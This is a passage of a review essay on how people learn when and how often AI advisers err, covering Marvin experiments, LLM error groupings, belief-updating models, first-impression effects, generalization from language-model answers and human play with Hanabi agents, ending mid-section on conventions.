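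However, a lower score can also mean that Marvin was wrong more often. If all combinations of features are equally common, red squares make up a quarter of the objects, while red squares and small circles together make up half. Even someone who knew the boundary perfectly would then average 3 cents per object in the first case but only 2 in the second. Holding Marvin's accuracy constant avoids this problem. The platform allowed this, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that AIs with the same accuracy can produce different team scores. But the comparison of scores would be more convincing alongside a direct measure of learning, such as the share of wrong recommendations that workers overrode by the end.

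With the number of features fixed, workers also earned more when a conjunction contained more conditions, even though longer conjunctions are less parsimonious by the formal definition. "Small red squares", for example, takes longer to say than "squares". Bansal and colleagues explain that extra conditions make the errors more specific. Marvin then has fewer ways to fail, and a worker who never learns the boundary loses less. The evidence therefore suggests that boundaries with few separate regions are easier to learn, but it does not establish that shorter descriptions always are.

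Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could cope with a more complex boundary if they had a scratchpad that recorded the errors they had seen. Such a record might have been enough for the worker who relearned small red circles.

### One-sided and two-sided errors

In a further experiment, the researchers made Marvin's errors less regular. They varied the chance of an error inside the describable region (small circles, for example) and the chance of an error outside it. Errors are one-sided if they occur only inside the region, and two-sided if they occur both inside and outside it at different rates.

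The formula 20p − 16 gives the average earnings from accepting in each version.

| Error rate outside the region | Error rate inside | Accepting outside | Accepting inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | +4.0 cents | −16.0 cents |
| 0% | 85% | +4.0 cents | −13.0 cents |
| 0% | 70% | +4.0 cents | −10.0 cents |
| 15% | 85% | +1.0 cent | −13.0 cents |

In all four versions, the best policy is to accept outside the region and compute inside it. The share of workers who made the best choice rose to nearly 100 per cent over the game when errors were one-sided, but barely improved and stayed close to 50 per cent when errors were two-sided.

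When errors are one-sided, Marvin never fails outside the region. Every failure the worker sees therefore falls inside it, and anything the failures have in common may be part of the rule. With two-sided errors, Marvin can also fail outside the region, so a failure on a large blue square may be part of a pattern or an accident. A worker who looks for one rule that explains every failure will not find it.

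Workers were also more reluctant to accept when one-sided errors were less regular. In the version where Marvin erred 70 per cent of the time inside the region, fewer than half the workers accepted in some rounds when it was right. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that randomness makes Marvin harder to trust. But some of these rounds could have been lucky successes inside the region, where a worker who knew the boundary would also have refused.

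### Did people fail to learn, or did they play safe?

The result for two-sided errors does not prove that workers failed to learn the boundary. Outside the region, a worker who overrides Marvin gives up an average of only 1 cent per object, compared with 4 cents when errors are one-sided. A worker might know that Marvin does worse on small circles and still compute everything to avoid a loss of 16 cents.

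They would also have had trouble finding out that accepting Marvin's recommendations outside the region was worthwhile, because its accuracy there was 85 per cent, only five points above the threshold. Given sampling error, a person would have to watch about 200 of those recommendations to tell 85 per cent from 80 with reasonable confidence. If all the games were about as long as the one described above, where round 45 was near the halfway point, nobody saw that many. Workers could have learned where Marvin was less accurate without being able to tell whether it was accurate enough anywhere.

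Caution probably does not explain the whole result. A worker who computes every answer makes the best choice on every object inside the region and on none outside it. If a quarter of the objects were inside, a group of such workers would make the best choice 25 per cent of the time, not the observed 50. A mixture of cautious workers, guessers and people with half-right theories could produce the higher figure. Comparing how often workers overrode Marvin inside and outside the region would help to separate them. Workers who have learned nothing or who always play safe override equally often in both, while those who have learned part of the boundary override more often inside it. Asking workers to predict when Marvin would fail would be better still, because they could say that he was usually right about large squares without staking 16 cents on it.

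Bansal also reports an experiment on the same platform in which team scores fell much further with two-sided errors than with one-sided ones. Scores would have fallen even if everyone had learned the boundary, so the drop alone doesn't show that two-sided errors are harder to learn. At the rates in the table, with a quarter of the objects inside the region, perfect play earns 3 cents per object under one-sided errors and 0.75 cents under two-sided errors. The same experiment found that workers with wrong or uncertain mental models scored lowest, which is better evidence that knowing the boundary helped.

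*Beyond Accuracy* tested only one two-sided pattern, with an error rate outside the region close to the level at which accepting stops paying, so people may still be able to learn others. Suppose Marvin failed on 85 per cent of small circles and 2 per cent of everything else. Accepting outside the region would earn 3.6 cents, nearly as much as if Marvin made no errors there, and most of the failures a worker saw would still be on small circles.

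The researchers dropped the quarter of workers with the lowest scores, to remove people who were not trying. This left about 19 of the 25 in each version. Careless workers are a problem in this kind of research. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, stopped recruiting online after a pilot in which they trusted only two of six people to have understood the task. But an honest worker who never found the boundary would also be expected to score low. If a quarter of the workers in some version learned nothing, the rule would remove most of them, and the remaining workers would all seem to have learned. An attention check unrelated to Marvin would have caught careless workers without removing slow learners.

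Removing the weakest players makes the success under one-sided errors look better than it was, because "most users" means most of those who remained. It also makes the poor result under two-sided errors more striking, because the remaining players still did poorly.

### Do real systems have failures that people can learn?

The researchers wrote the rule behind Marvin's errors, but an older experiment with a real system suggests that people can sometimes learn patterns of failure that nobody designed. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), people forecast whether Vicki, a program that answered questions about images, would get a question right. Those who first practised on 50 images with immediate feedback were 13 percentage points more accurate than those who had no feedback, though the test was small, with two people per question in each group. They learned, for instance, that Vicki was bad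 at careful counting and based its numbers on the rough layout of the scene. They also had some idea of which wrong answer it would give.

Stringham and colleagues asked whether the errors of language models form groups large enough to be worth learning. They measured each group's coverage, which is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group, and its error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. A good pattern has high values for both. "Difficult problems" might cover most of a model's errors but include many questions it gets right. An exact description of a single failed question has a very high error ratio but almost no coverage.

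The researchers set the threshold at an error ratio of 0.5, which means the model gets one question in three wrong. Under Marvin's payoffs the threshold would be 0.25, because accepting is no longer worthwhile once the AI is wrong one time in five.

In a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems grouped by the skill each required, five groups passed for the language model GPT-3.5-turbo and together covered 37.6 per cent of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one group passed, and it covered 11.2 per cent. A person who learned that one pattern perfectly would still meet almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors outside it. In Bansal's terms, the errors are two-sided. Both models are now old. The comparison suggests that better models may leave people fewer large patterns to learn, although grouping the problems another way might reveal patterns that grouping by skill misses.

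Even an accurate description of a pattern is not enough if people cannot tell which cases it covers. Stringham and colleagues gave 20 people written descriptions of where GPT-3.5-turbo did well and badly. Before and after reading them, participants judged whether they would use the model for the same 20 exam questions. Eighteen improved, but the gains depended on the subject. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 60 to 92 per cent for elementary mathematics and fell from 64 to 12 per cent for moral scenarios. Where accuracy fell, the researchers found that people seemed to have applied descriptions to questions they did not clearly fit. Marvin's workers never had this difficulty, because anyone could see whether an object was red or square. However, Stringham's study had few questions per subject and no untaught group to show how much people would have changed their answers anyway.

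Some errors may have no useful description. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats tasks as points on a line. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. If a task lies between two neighboring known points, at distance a from one and b from the other, the expected squared error is ab / (a + b). Halfway across a gap of length 2 this is 0.5, and halfway across a gap of length 8 it is 2. The error is small near the known points and large in the middle of wide gaps, but the user cannot see where the points are.

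Such a user has to learn the AI's reliability piece by piece, instead of looking for a rule like "small circles". Gans shows mathematically that this is slow, even for a sophisticated learner, when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. This fits the finding that more features lowered scores in Marvin's game, although Gans's result describes an idealized learner and was not a test of people. The model also implies that a better AI is not necessarily easier to understand. Doubling the number of known points halves the gaps between them and so reduces errors, but the ratio of wide gaps to narrow ones stays the same in width, and the user still cannot see the gaps.

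Few studies have directly compared different patterns of AI error. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, makes the same point and notes that a team's performance depends on whether the person can detect errors and understand the system's behaviour. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) placed an AI's mistakes at the beginning, at the end or at random points of a sequence, and studied the effect on the trust of 364 people. Their experiment is more about how people react to the timing of errors than whether they can tell which cases will go wrong. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, distinguish between a pattern that matches what users expect and one that they can clearly perceive, but leave how easily people learn each pattern to later work.

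### When the result comes late

Unlike many users, Marvin's workers also had only one adviser and learned the result of each decision before the next one began, so they knew which recommendation had cost them money. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied people who had to work out for themselves which recommendation had caused a bad result. Twenty-six players commanded a small naval force with five aircraft. One AI recommended how many aircraft to send to defend their own carrier, and another how many to send to attack the enemy's. Each game had up to seven rounds of decisions, and early choices affected what was possible later.

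Players changed their approach more after bad games than after good ones, but often changed the wrong thing. They tended to blame one of the advisers for a loss and to revise decisions that had little to do with it. After a failure, they knew that something had gone wrong but not what, so they could have become more confident in a mistaken view of an adviser the longer they played.

Part of the difficulty came from the study's design, which used well-trained advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games. Adviser quality therefore changed from game to game, and players had to separate it from the difficulty of the game. Players could see a running score, so they had some feedback during play, though it was incomplete.

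## How fast do beliefs about an agent's accuracy change, and do they become right?

People may learn how often an agent is wrong even if they can't tell which cases it will get wrong. The error rate should be easier to learn because it is a single number, and every case with a known result is evidence about it. Researchers study this learning by repeatedly asking people to forecast how often the agent will fail and comparing their answers with the agent's record.

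Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, used trivia to track beliefs about accuracy. They had 203 workers on Mechanical Turk answer 16 sets of 12 questions, four sets each on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, workers estimated how many questions they and another player had each got right. The other player was an AI system for half the workers and a person for the other half. Two-thirds of the workers then saw both true scores, while the rest never saw any.

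For each topic, the researchers picked language models that scored about as well as the human players. So if workers rated the AI higher than the person, the difference came from their beliefs about AI, not from the scores they saw.

### A high starting point and a quick correction

Workers who got no feedback estimated that the AI had scored 3.0 points more per set than they had, and that another person had scored only 0.8 points more. Before they had any evidence about either, people expected the AI to be much better at trivia than a human stranger.

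Workers who saw the true scores changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Some of the initial bias remained after all 16 sets. Workers still rated a strong AI player about 0.6 points higher than an equally good person. The difference was about 0.2 points for weak players.

These remaining gaps are small, but they show how differently workers rated the AI and a person, not how accurate the ratings were. Beliefs about accuracy settled quickly, but not on the right value. The weak players, both human and AI, scored about three points per set below the average worker. By the end, workers still gave them roughly the same score as they gave themselves, so at least one of the two estimates was well off. Feedback also did little to correct workers' estimates of their own performance.

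### One ability or several?

Kelly and colleagues also wanted to know whether people think of an AI as good or bad in general, or as better at some topics than others. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains a score by a person's ability and the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)),

where a is ability and d is difficulty. If the two are equal, p is 0.5 and the expected score is 6 out of 12. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, p is about 0.73 and the expected score is nearly 9.

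The researchers applied the model to workers' estimates of scores as well as to real scores. For the estimates, *a* was the ability a worker believed the other player had. They compared a version with one believed ability per player to a version with four, one for each topic. The four-ability version better predicted estimates that the researchers had held back. For the AI, it gave those estimates a typical probability of about 18 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the one-ability version and 8 per cent for guessing evenly among the 13 possible scores. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that people notice an AI's strengths and weaknesses.

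People also expected an agent's accuracy on different topics to rise and fall together, much more for an AI than for a person. For example, after the first round of four sets, workers with a weak AI lowered their estimates for all four topics by a similar amount. They should have raised their estimates for mathematics and video games, where they had already been underrating the AI. By the last round, their estimates for the different topics were still too close together.

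It is partly sensible for workers to rely on the other player's overall average. Before the final set, a worker had seen 15 of that player's scores, but only three on the final set's topic. If a player gets half the questions right, chance alone moves the average of three sets by about one point, and the average of 15 sets by less than half a point. But workers had just as few results per topic for a human player, and the true scores of humans and AIs varied across topics in much the same way, so the lack of evidence cannot explain why workers saw the AI as more uniform.

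It may also matter that the AI got some questions right and some wrong in every topic. Workers could see each question's topic, just as Marvin's users could see which objects were small circles, but they had to learn four accuracy rates instead of one region where the AI always failed.

People seem to rely on their own performance more when estimating another person's accuracy than when estimating an AI's. In the group without feedback, workers who thought they had done badly on a set expected another person to have done badly too, but their estimates of the AI stayed about the same. That may be one reason the initial estimates for AI were so high, since workers didn't lower them when they struggled with a hard set.

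### Updating one result at a time

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked for a forecast after every result instead of after a set of 12 questions. Their 240 participants used what seemed to be one AI assistant for three tasks of ten cases each: finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures. In each of the 7,200 trials, people chose whether to let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

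The researchers used Beta-Binomial updating as the standard for judging whether people learned fast enough. It is a form of Bayes' rule for events that either happen or do not, and it treats a person's starting belief as a set of imagined past cases. For example, Beta(8, 2) represents eight imagined successes and two imagined failures. Its mean is 8/10, so the person expects the AI to be right 80 per cent of the time. Its strength is 10, the total number of imagined cases.

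The person then adds real cases to the imagined ones. If the AI gets 5 out of 10 right, the belief becomes Beta(13, 7), with a mean of 13/20, or 0.65. This is halfway between the real success rate of 0.5 and the imagined rate of 0.8 because there were ten cases of each kind.

A half-rate learner adjusts half as much as a Bayesian would. In this example, the Bayesian lowers their estimate by 0.15, so the half-rate learner lowers theirs by 0.075, to about 0.73.

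Biswas and colleagues found that people changed their beliefs in the right direction after successes and failures, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. The slope of actual belief changes against the required changes was 0.52, where 1 would be full Bayesian updating and 0 would be no updating.

### Is slow updating a mistake?

Whether 0.52 counts as an error depends on how strong people's starting beliefs were. The table covers hypothetical people who all start at 0.80, see the agent get 5 out of 10 right, and follow Bayes' rule exactly.

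| Starting belief | Strength | Belief after 5 right out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(4, 1) | 5 | 0.60 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 10 | 0.65 |
| Beta(16, 4) | 20 | 0.70 |
| Beta(24, 6) | 30 | 0.725 |

The person in the last row makes no mistake but ends up with the same belief as the half-rate learner with a strength of 10. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to measure the strength of the starting belief separately.

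Biswas and colleagues estimated the strength of people's beliefs by asking them before each task what they would believe about the AI's accuracy if its next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Under the Beta-Binomial model, the gap between the two answers equals 1/(strength + 1). A strength of 10 gives a gap of about 9 points on the 100-point scale, and a strength of 30 gives a gap of about 3. A difference of six points on a slider can therefore determine whether someone appears to be a slow learner or a perfect one. People who answer in round numbers could easily be off by that much. They might also overestimate how strongly they would react, which would make their actual learning look slow by comparison.

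Only 3,430 of the 7,200 trials had answers that passed the researchers' strictest checks. The slope stayed between 0.47 and 0.49 when they repeated the analysis with looser checks, and with an assumed strength of 5, 10 or 20 where people's answers failed. This is only limited reassurance, because the assumed values applied to only about a third of the cases in those analyses, and the rest still depended on the hypothetical questions.

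The same researchers later reanalysed their data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that the average combined two kinds of behaviour. After 67.3 per cent of trials, people did not change their forecast. Among the forecasts that did change, the slope was 0.95, close to full Bayesian updating. Selecting the forecasts that changed also selects for larger changes, so this slope doesn't show that people learn perfectly once they start to learn. Still, people mostly left the slider alone and occasionally moved it a good deal, rather than consistently updating at half speed.

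People may also leave a forecast unchanged when their belief has shifted only slightly. If someone's belief is Beta(8, 2), one success should raise their forecast from 80 to about 82, which hardly seems worth reporting, while one failure should lower it to about 73. Consistent with this, people were much more likely to change their forecast when the result was far from what they had expected.

The clearest evidence on whether beliefs became right comes from comparing forecasts with the AI's actual record, which avoids the problem of strength. People who changed their forecast at least once in the experiment began a task 30.5 points away from the AI's accuracy on average and ended it 21.1 points away, so they closed less than a third of the gap after ten results with full feedback. A Bayesian with a starting strength of about 22 would have made the same progress. People who never changed their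 forecast stayed 29.5 points off, although the results they saw were just as far from their expectations as everyone else's.

A strength of 22 could be reasonable. Someone who has used language models to correct their writing for years has seen far more than 22 corrections, and has good reason to doubt that ten bad ones reveal the AI's true accuracy. Holding such a strong belief without that experience would be a mistake. The experiment did not establish where people's starting beliefs came from, though people who generally trusted automation more expected higher accuracy at the start, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point trust scale.

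Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, raise a more general difficulty, which is that when people don't know how a source of information produces its messages, researchers must make assumptions about how those people think it works before they can compare them with a single Bayesian answer. Beta-Binomial updating assumes that the AI has one fixed accuracy and that the order of its successes and failures doesn't matter. A person who suspects that the AI is improving, or that the next case is harder than the last, would be right to update differently.

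### The weight of the latest result

People do seem to care about the order. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared eight models of learning using data from 240 students who classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each of 120 to 160 ships, the students saw the correct answer and said how likely the adviser was to be right about the next one.

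One of the models was the Beta-Binomial. Another was the delta rule, which moves a belief part of the way towards each new result:

new belief = old belief + α × (result − old belief).

A delta-rule learner changes its belief about an adviser's accuracy by a fraction α, the learning rate, of the gap between that belief and the latest result, which is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong. One failure lowers a belief of 0.75 to about 0.73 if α is 0.03, and to 0.45 if α is 0.4. The learner gives the hundredth result as much weight as the first, whereas a Bayesian's adjustments shrink as evidence builds up.

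The model that fitted best overall ran two delta rules, one slow and one fast. It normally used the slow estimate but switched to the fast one when the two were far apart, for instance after a surprising failure. The slow rate was between 0.01 and 0.04 in every condition, and the fast rate was mostly between 0.2 and 0.45. Among students whose data clearly favoured one model, the Beta-Binomial model fitted best for only 0 to 9 per cent. The figure was only 4 per cent even in a condition where the adviser's accuracy stayed constant, as the model assumes, at 75 per cent.

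This helps explain how people can learn too slowly and still overreact. At a learning rate of 0.03, it takes about 23 results to remove half of an initial error, so most of the error would remain after ten trials. Yet one or two failures can sharply lower someone's estimate of the agent's accuracy for a short time. A single forecast made just after a failure is therefore a poor guide to what that person has learned over the long run.

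But the students varied a good deal. Depending on the condition, a model with no learning best fitted between 7 and 47 per cent of those with clear results, even after the researchers had excluded 20 people who seemed disengaged. The slider also reset to 50 each time, so students had to move it to give any other answer, which may have encouraged more small changes than a slider that stayed where they left it.

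### Taking beliefs from one task to the next

Participants in a study by Biswas and colleagues used the same assistant for three tasks, and they did not start afresh with each one. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a belief 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. If one person finished the grammar task at 40 and another at 80, they would begin the travel task about 12 to 17 points apart, before either had seen the assistant plan a trip.

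Temperament may explain some of this, since an optimist will give high forecasts at the end of one task and at the start of another even if the first has no influence on the second. The researchers' main analysis allowed for such differences between people and gave an estimate of 3.0 points, compared with 4.3 in a simpler analysis. The AI's true accuracy on the previous task is better evidence, because it depended on the order the researchers had assigned and not on anyone's personality. It also predicted people's starting belief on the next task, but it added nothing once the analysis included their belief at the end of the previous task.

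Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of beliefs as the rational standard, but this seems too strict. An assistant that makes careless mistakes in one task may well be careless in another, and people had no reason to think its accuracies were unrelated. Carrying beliefs over happened to mislead people in this experiment because the three accuracies were 30, 60 and 90 per cent, and each came up once. Anyone who had just finished with the 90 per cent assistant was certain to meet a worse one next, but could not have known that.

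The carry-over is harder to defend when people have evidence that the tasks differ, as Kelly's workers did. They saw the AI's scores on all four topics and still expected the scores to move together. The two experiments suggest that people keep something like one overall opinion of an AI and adjust it slightly for the task. This opinion forms quickly because every result contributes to it, but it can be a poor guide to any particular task.

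### First impressions

Studies of first impressions suggest that early results do not always lose their influence, even though they should if the latest result has a large effect. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 116 people the same 40 pictures of insects, spiders and similar animals, each named by a simulated classifier. Of the names, 19 were correct and 21 were wrong. Some people saw all the correct names first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Some had taken at least a year of university entomology courses, and the others knew little or nothing about the subject. Participants had to spot the errors themselves, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five pictures.

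Among people who knew about insects, those who saw the errors first had much lower average trust. This alone is not evidence of bias, because even someone who kept a perfect tally would have counted an average accuracy over the eight ratings of about 17 per cent if the errors came first and about 80 per cent if they came last. The change in trust is a better test. A perfect tally would end at 47.5 per cent in either order, after rising by 47.5 points if the errors came first and falling by 52.5 points if they came last. But experts who saw the correct names first lost far more trust when the classifier began to fail than the other experts gained when it began to succeed.

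First impressions of an agent's accuracy depend on what a person can check. Novices trusted the agent about equally whether or not its errors came first. They often could not tell that a name was wrong, so a run of early errors did not give them a bad impression.

*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) later linked first impressions to people's decisions. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), people who saw the system's strengths early made more errors because they relied on it too much, while those who saw its weaknesses early made fewer errors but underestimated it. Kelly and colleagues add that people with good first impressions predicted the system's performance more accurately. Beliefs about an AI can thus be more accurate on average and still lead to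 worse decisions, if they make people stop checking it.

It is not clear why the effect of early results lasted in these studies but faded in Strickland's. Feedback may explain the difference. Strickland's students saw the correct answer after every ship, while Nourani's participants had to decide for themselves whether each name was right, and an expert who already distrusted the classifier may have found fault with correct names too. But feedback may not be enough. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people got immediate feedback, yet their trust still reflected the automation's initial reliability and did not follow its later changes. That study measured trust, which can differ from a forecast of accuracy.

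### What one answer suggests about another

In the studies so far, people predicted an agent's performance on a kind of task for which they already had repeated evidence. Users of a language model often have to decide whether to trust it with a question unlike any they have asked it before. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people do this the human generalization function. It is written b(x | x′, f) and gives a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after the person has seen its answer to a different question, x′.

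To measure how beliefs change, researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them the model's answer to another question, and asked again about the first. They collected 18,972 examples from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no change in belief, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that were likely to change beliefs, and used more of those in later rounds.

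For new pairs, the trained model predicted that people would change their belief 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer, but only 32 per cent after a right one. The difficulty of the questions also seemed to matter. If an AI model correctly answers a basic question about colours, people learn little about its ability in chemistry, but if it gets the question wrong, they are more likely to doubt that ability too.

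One might judge a student this way, but doing so with a language model can lead to mistakes. People who saw Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do a piece of arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. The model also tracked which players had swapped positions in one football puzzle, but failed on another with nearly the same wording.

Such mistakes can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the first may correctly conclude that it is good only for arithmetic. Users of the second may conclude that it can do all mathematics, and will then get wrong answers to every question about single-variable calculus.

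The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models, using their trained model to stand in for people's beliefs. When wrong and missed answers were equally bad, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When a user would need to be 99 per cent sure before relying on an answer, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca came first with 0.392.

That reversal is weaker than it looks. With such high stakes, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are about the questions a model gets wrong, and both scores imply that this confidence averaged a little over 60 per cent. The calculation also adjusts for the number of errors, so making fewer of them doesn't improve GPT-4's score. People generalize from the correct answers they see, and a better model gives them more of these, which raises their confidence on all questions, including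 those it gets wrong. The result does show that people could not predict GPT-4's failures any better than Alpaca's.

All eight models are now old, so their ranking is little help in choosing among current ones. People's expectations may also have changed, and Vafa and colleagues recommend collecting new data as users become more familiar with language models. Participants saw only one answer at a time, so the study measures first guesses about an unfamiliar model rather than what people believe after months of using the same one.

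Later work supports the idea that people judge AI by human standards of difficulty. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for language models. Anthis and colleagues report that the same pair found that people gave lower estimates of accuracy after an error on an easy task than after one on a hard task. The effect also appeared in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), in which people watched an AI look for pedestrians near railway tracks and rated its performance. They took off about 30 points when it missed someone who was barely visible, and about 12 more when a human would have spotted the person easily.

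The extra penalty for easy failures would make sense for a human colleague, because someone who fails at easy work will usually fail at hard work too. It makes sense for an AI only if the easy failure has the same cause as the harder ones. A language model that miscounts the letters in a word may still be good at law, and a user who expects less of it on every task after the miscount will start to reject correct legal answers.

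## What do people read into a Hanabi agent's moves?

People can learn how often an adviser is right without any idea why it gives the advice it does, but Hanabi players have to think about their partner's reasons from the first turn. They can't see their own cards and they get few hints, so they decide what to do partly by asking why their partner gave this hint and not another. When the partner is an agent trained by self-play, the reason may be one that no person would think of.

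### One hint with two meanings

Suppose the blue 1 is on the table and one of the two blue 4s is in the discard pile. The agent uses a hint token to tell its human partner that exactly one of their cards is blue. The partner can see no other blue cards, so eight are unaccounted for: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, the last 4 and the 5. Only a 2 can be played next on the blue stack. Going only by the hint's literal content, the card has a 2 in 8 chance of being playable.

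The player plays it anyway. They reason that a partner would be unlikely to use a token on one blue card unless the team needed it, and with most human partners they would be right. But the card is the last blue 4. The team loses a life and the 4 goes to the discard pile, so the blue stack can never get past 3 and the team's highest possible score drops from 25 to 23.

The hint was a signal to discard the fifth card in the hand and had nothing to do with the blue card. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) mentions that some real agents use colour hints this way, even though they were trained with Other-Play, a method designed to prevent arbitrary conventions. A copy of such an agent would have discarded its fifth card, regained the hint token and kept the blue 4.

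The player sees only that the play failed. The agent may have made a mistake, it may use hints only to state facts, or the hint may have been a code for something else. The easiest lesson to learn over the next few games is not to play a card just because the agent has named its colour. That would save the blue 4 next time, but the player would still keep fifth cards that the agent's code marks for discarding.

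To discover the code, the player has to look at a card the hint did not point to, their own fifth card. They can't see it when the hint comes, so they would have to keep track of it until they played or discarded it, then notice that the team could spare it. The agent's response to the player's own hints is a better clue. Copies in self-play share one policy, so an agent that gives colour hints as a code also responds to them as a code, discarding its fifth card each time the player names a colour.

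Suppose an agent without the code would do this on one turn in five. The chance of it happening after three colour hints in a row would be 1 in 125, so a player looking for the pattern could find it within a game or two. But most players would be watching the cards they had just hinted at. Siu and colleagues believe human teammates could not read such conventions "without extensive observation", and none of the experiments described below measured whether anyone worked one out.

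### Why a hint looks like an instruction

The player in the example assumed that a hint must be about something they could do. Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba (2017) built an agent around this assumption in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*. They took it from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation expect each other to be relevant and unambiguous. In Hanabi, a relevant hint concerns a card the player can act on now, and an unambiguous one identifies that card.

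Their agent uses a simple prediction of what the player will do with each card a hint points to:

- if the card could be playable, given what the player knows, they will play it
- otherwise, if it could be one the team can spare, they will discard it
- otherwise they will keep it.

The agent rejects any hint that it predicts would lead to the wrong play or discard, so it would never have pointed out the blue 4.

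This kind of misreading can happen without a secret code. Eger and colleagues describe a player with four red cards, none playable. The player learns a good deal from a hint about red, and a program that plays only cards certain to be playable will store the information and wait. A person is likely to conclude that one of the four is playable, perhaps judging by the order in which they drew them. Casual players may take hints even more simply. In *The depth of Hanabi*, vEnhance (2023) recalls early games with friends in which a clue meant "play all".

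Eger and colleagues' simulations suggest how much scores can fall when a player reads intentions into hints that have none. The simulations compared their full agent, which uses these rules both to give hints and to interpret its partner's, with a baseline agent that gives informative hints and sometimes random ones. Over 10,000 games per pairing, two full agents averaged 17.1 points, two baseline agents averaged 12.8, and a full agent with a baseline partner averaged 6.9. The mixed pair did worse partly because the full agent treated random hints as instructions, and partly because the baseline agent could not always use the hints it received.

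The researchers then had 224 people each play a first game with the baseline, the full agent, or a version that gave hints by the new rules but did not use them to interpret the player's hints. People scored higher with this last version than with the baseline. Scores with the full agent varied more, with many good games and many poor ones, and its advantage over the baseline was not quite significant. This may be because the full agent acts on its guesses about what a hint is for, so a person who gives hints for other reasons can lead it into mistakes.

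Many participants played on, for a total of 1,211 games. Scores with the full agent rose slightly, while scores with the baseline fell. Eger and colleagues suggest that players came to expect purposeful hints, which misled them whenever they played with the baseline again. This explanation is plausible, but the program chose an agent at random for each new game without telling the player which it was, so people were learning about a mixture of three partners. Players also chose whether to continue, so the later games came disproportionately from the keenest ones.

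Agents designed around people's expectations still scored lower with people than human partners did. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), such agents averaged 15 points with people, while pairs of people on the website hanab.live averaged 17. The comparison is rough because the two groups of players were different.

### Off-belief learning

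A developer can stop an agent from inventing codes, rather than teach it what people expect. A code helps in ordinary self-play because the agent's partner is a copy of itself that responds to the code.

*Off-Belief Learning* removes this advantage by changing what the agent assumes during training. When the agent interprets past moves, it assumes the player chose them at random. A random player's choice to name blue doesn't depend on the cards, so the hint reveals only which cards are blue. When the agent plans ahead, it assumes that both partners will play sensibly from now on, using the facts they have. It therefore learns to give useful facts but gains nothing from a code, because its training partner would ignore the code. Researchers call this grounded play. Two grounded agents average 20.92 points together, so a team can do well in Hanabi without conventions.

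The training can be repeated to produce higher-level agents. A level-2 agent assumes that past moves came from a level-1 (grounded) player instead of a random one, so it can infer, for instance, that a partner who passes up an apparently good move probably knows a reason not to make it. A level-3 agent assumes that past moves came from a level-2 player, and so on.

This method also makes it easier to learn about an agent because, in theory, every training run at a given level ends with the same policy. What a person learns about one level-2 agent should therefore apply to the next. Ordinary self-play lacks this consistency. Bard and colleagues found that teams of learning agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero.

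Grounded play keeps the agent from adding unstated meaning to hints, but the player may still do so. When a level-1 agent names blue, it is only stating the card's colour, and a player who takes the hint as "play this card" still loses the blue 4. Conversely, if the player names blue to get a level-1 agent to play a card, the agent learns only the colour and may keep or discard the card.

### How much meaning players add to hints

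Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, measured how far players go beyond the literal content of hints. For every card that someone played, they calculated the chance of failure from the hints received and the cards in view. They then compared the average of these chances with the share of plays that did fail:

convention gap = predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

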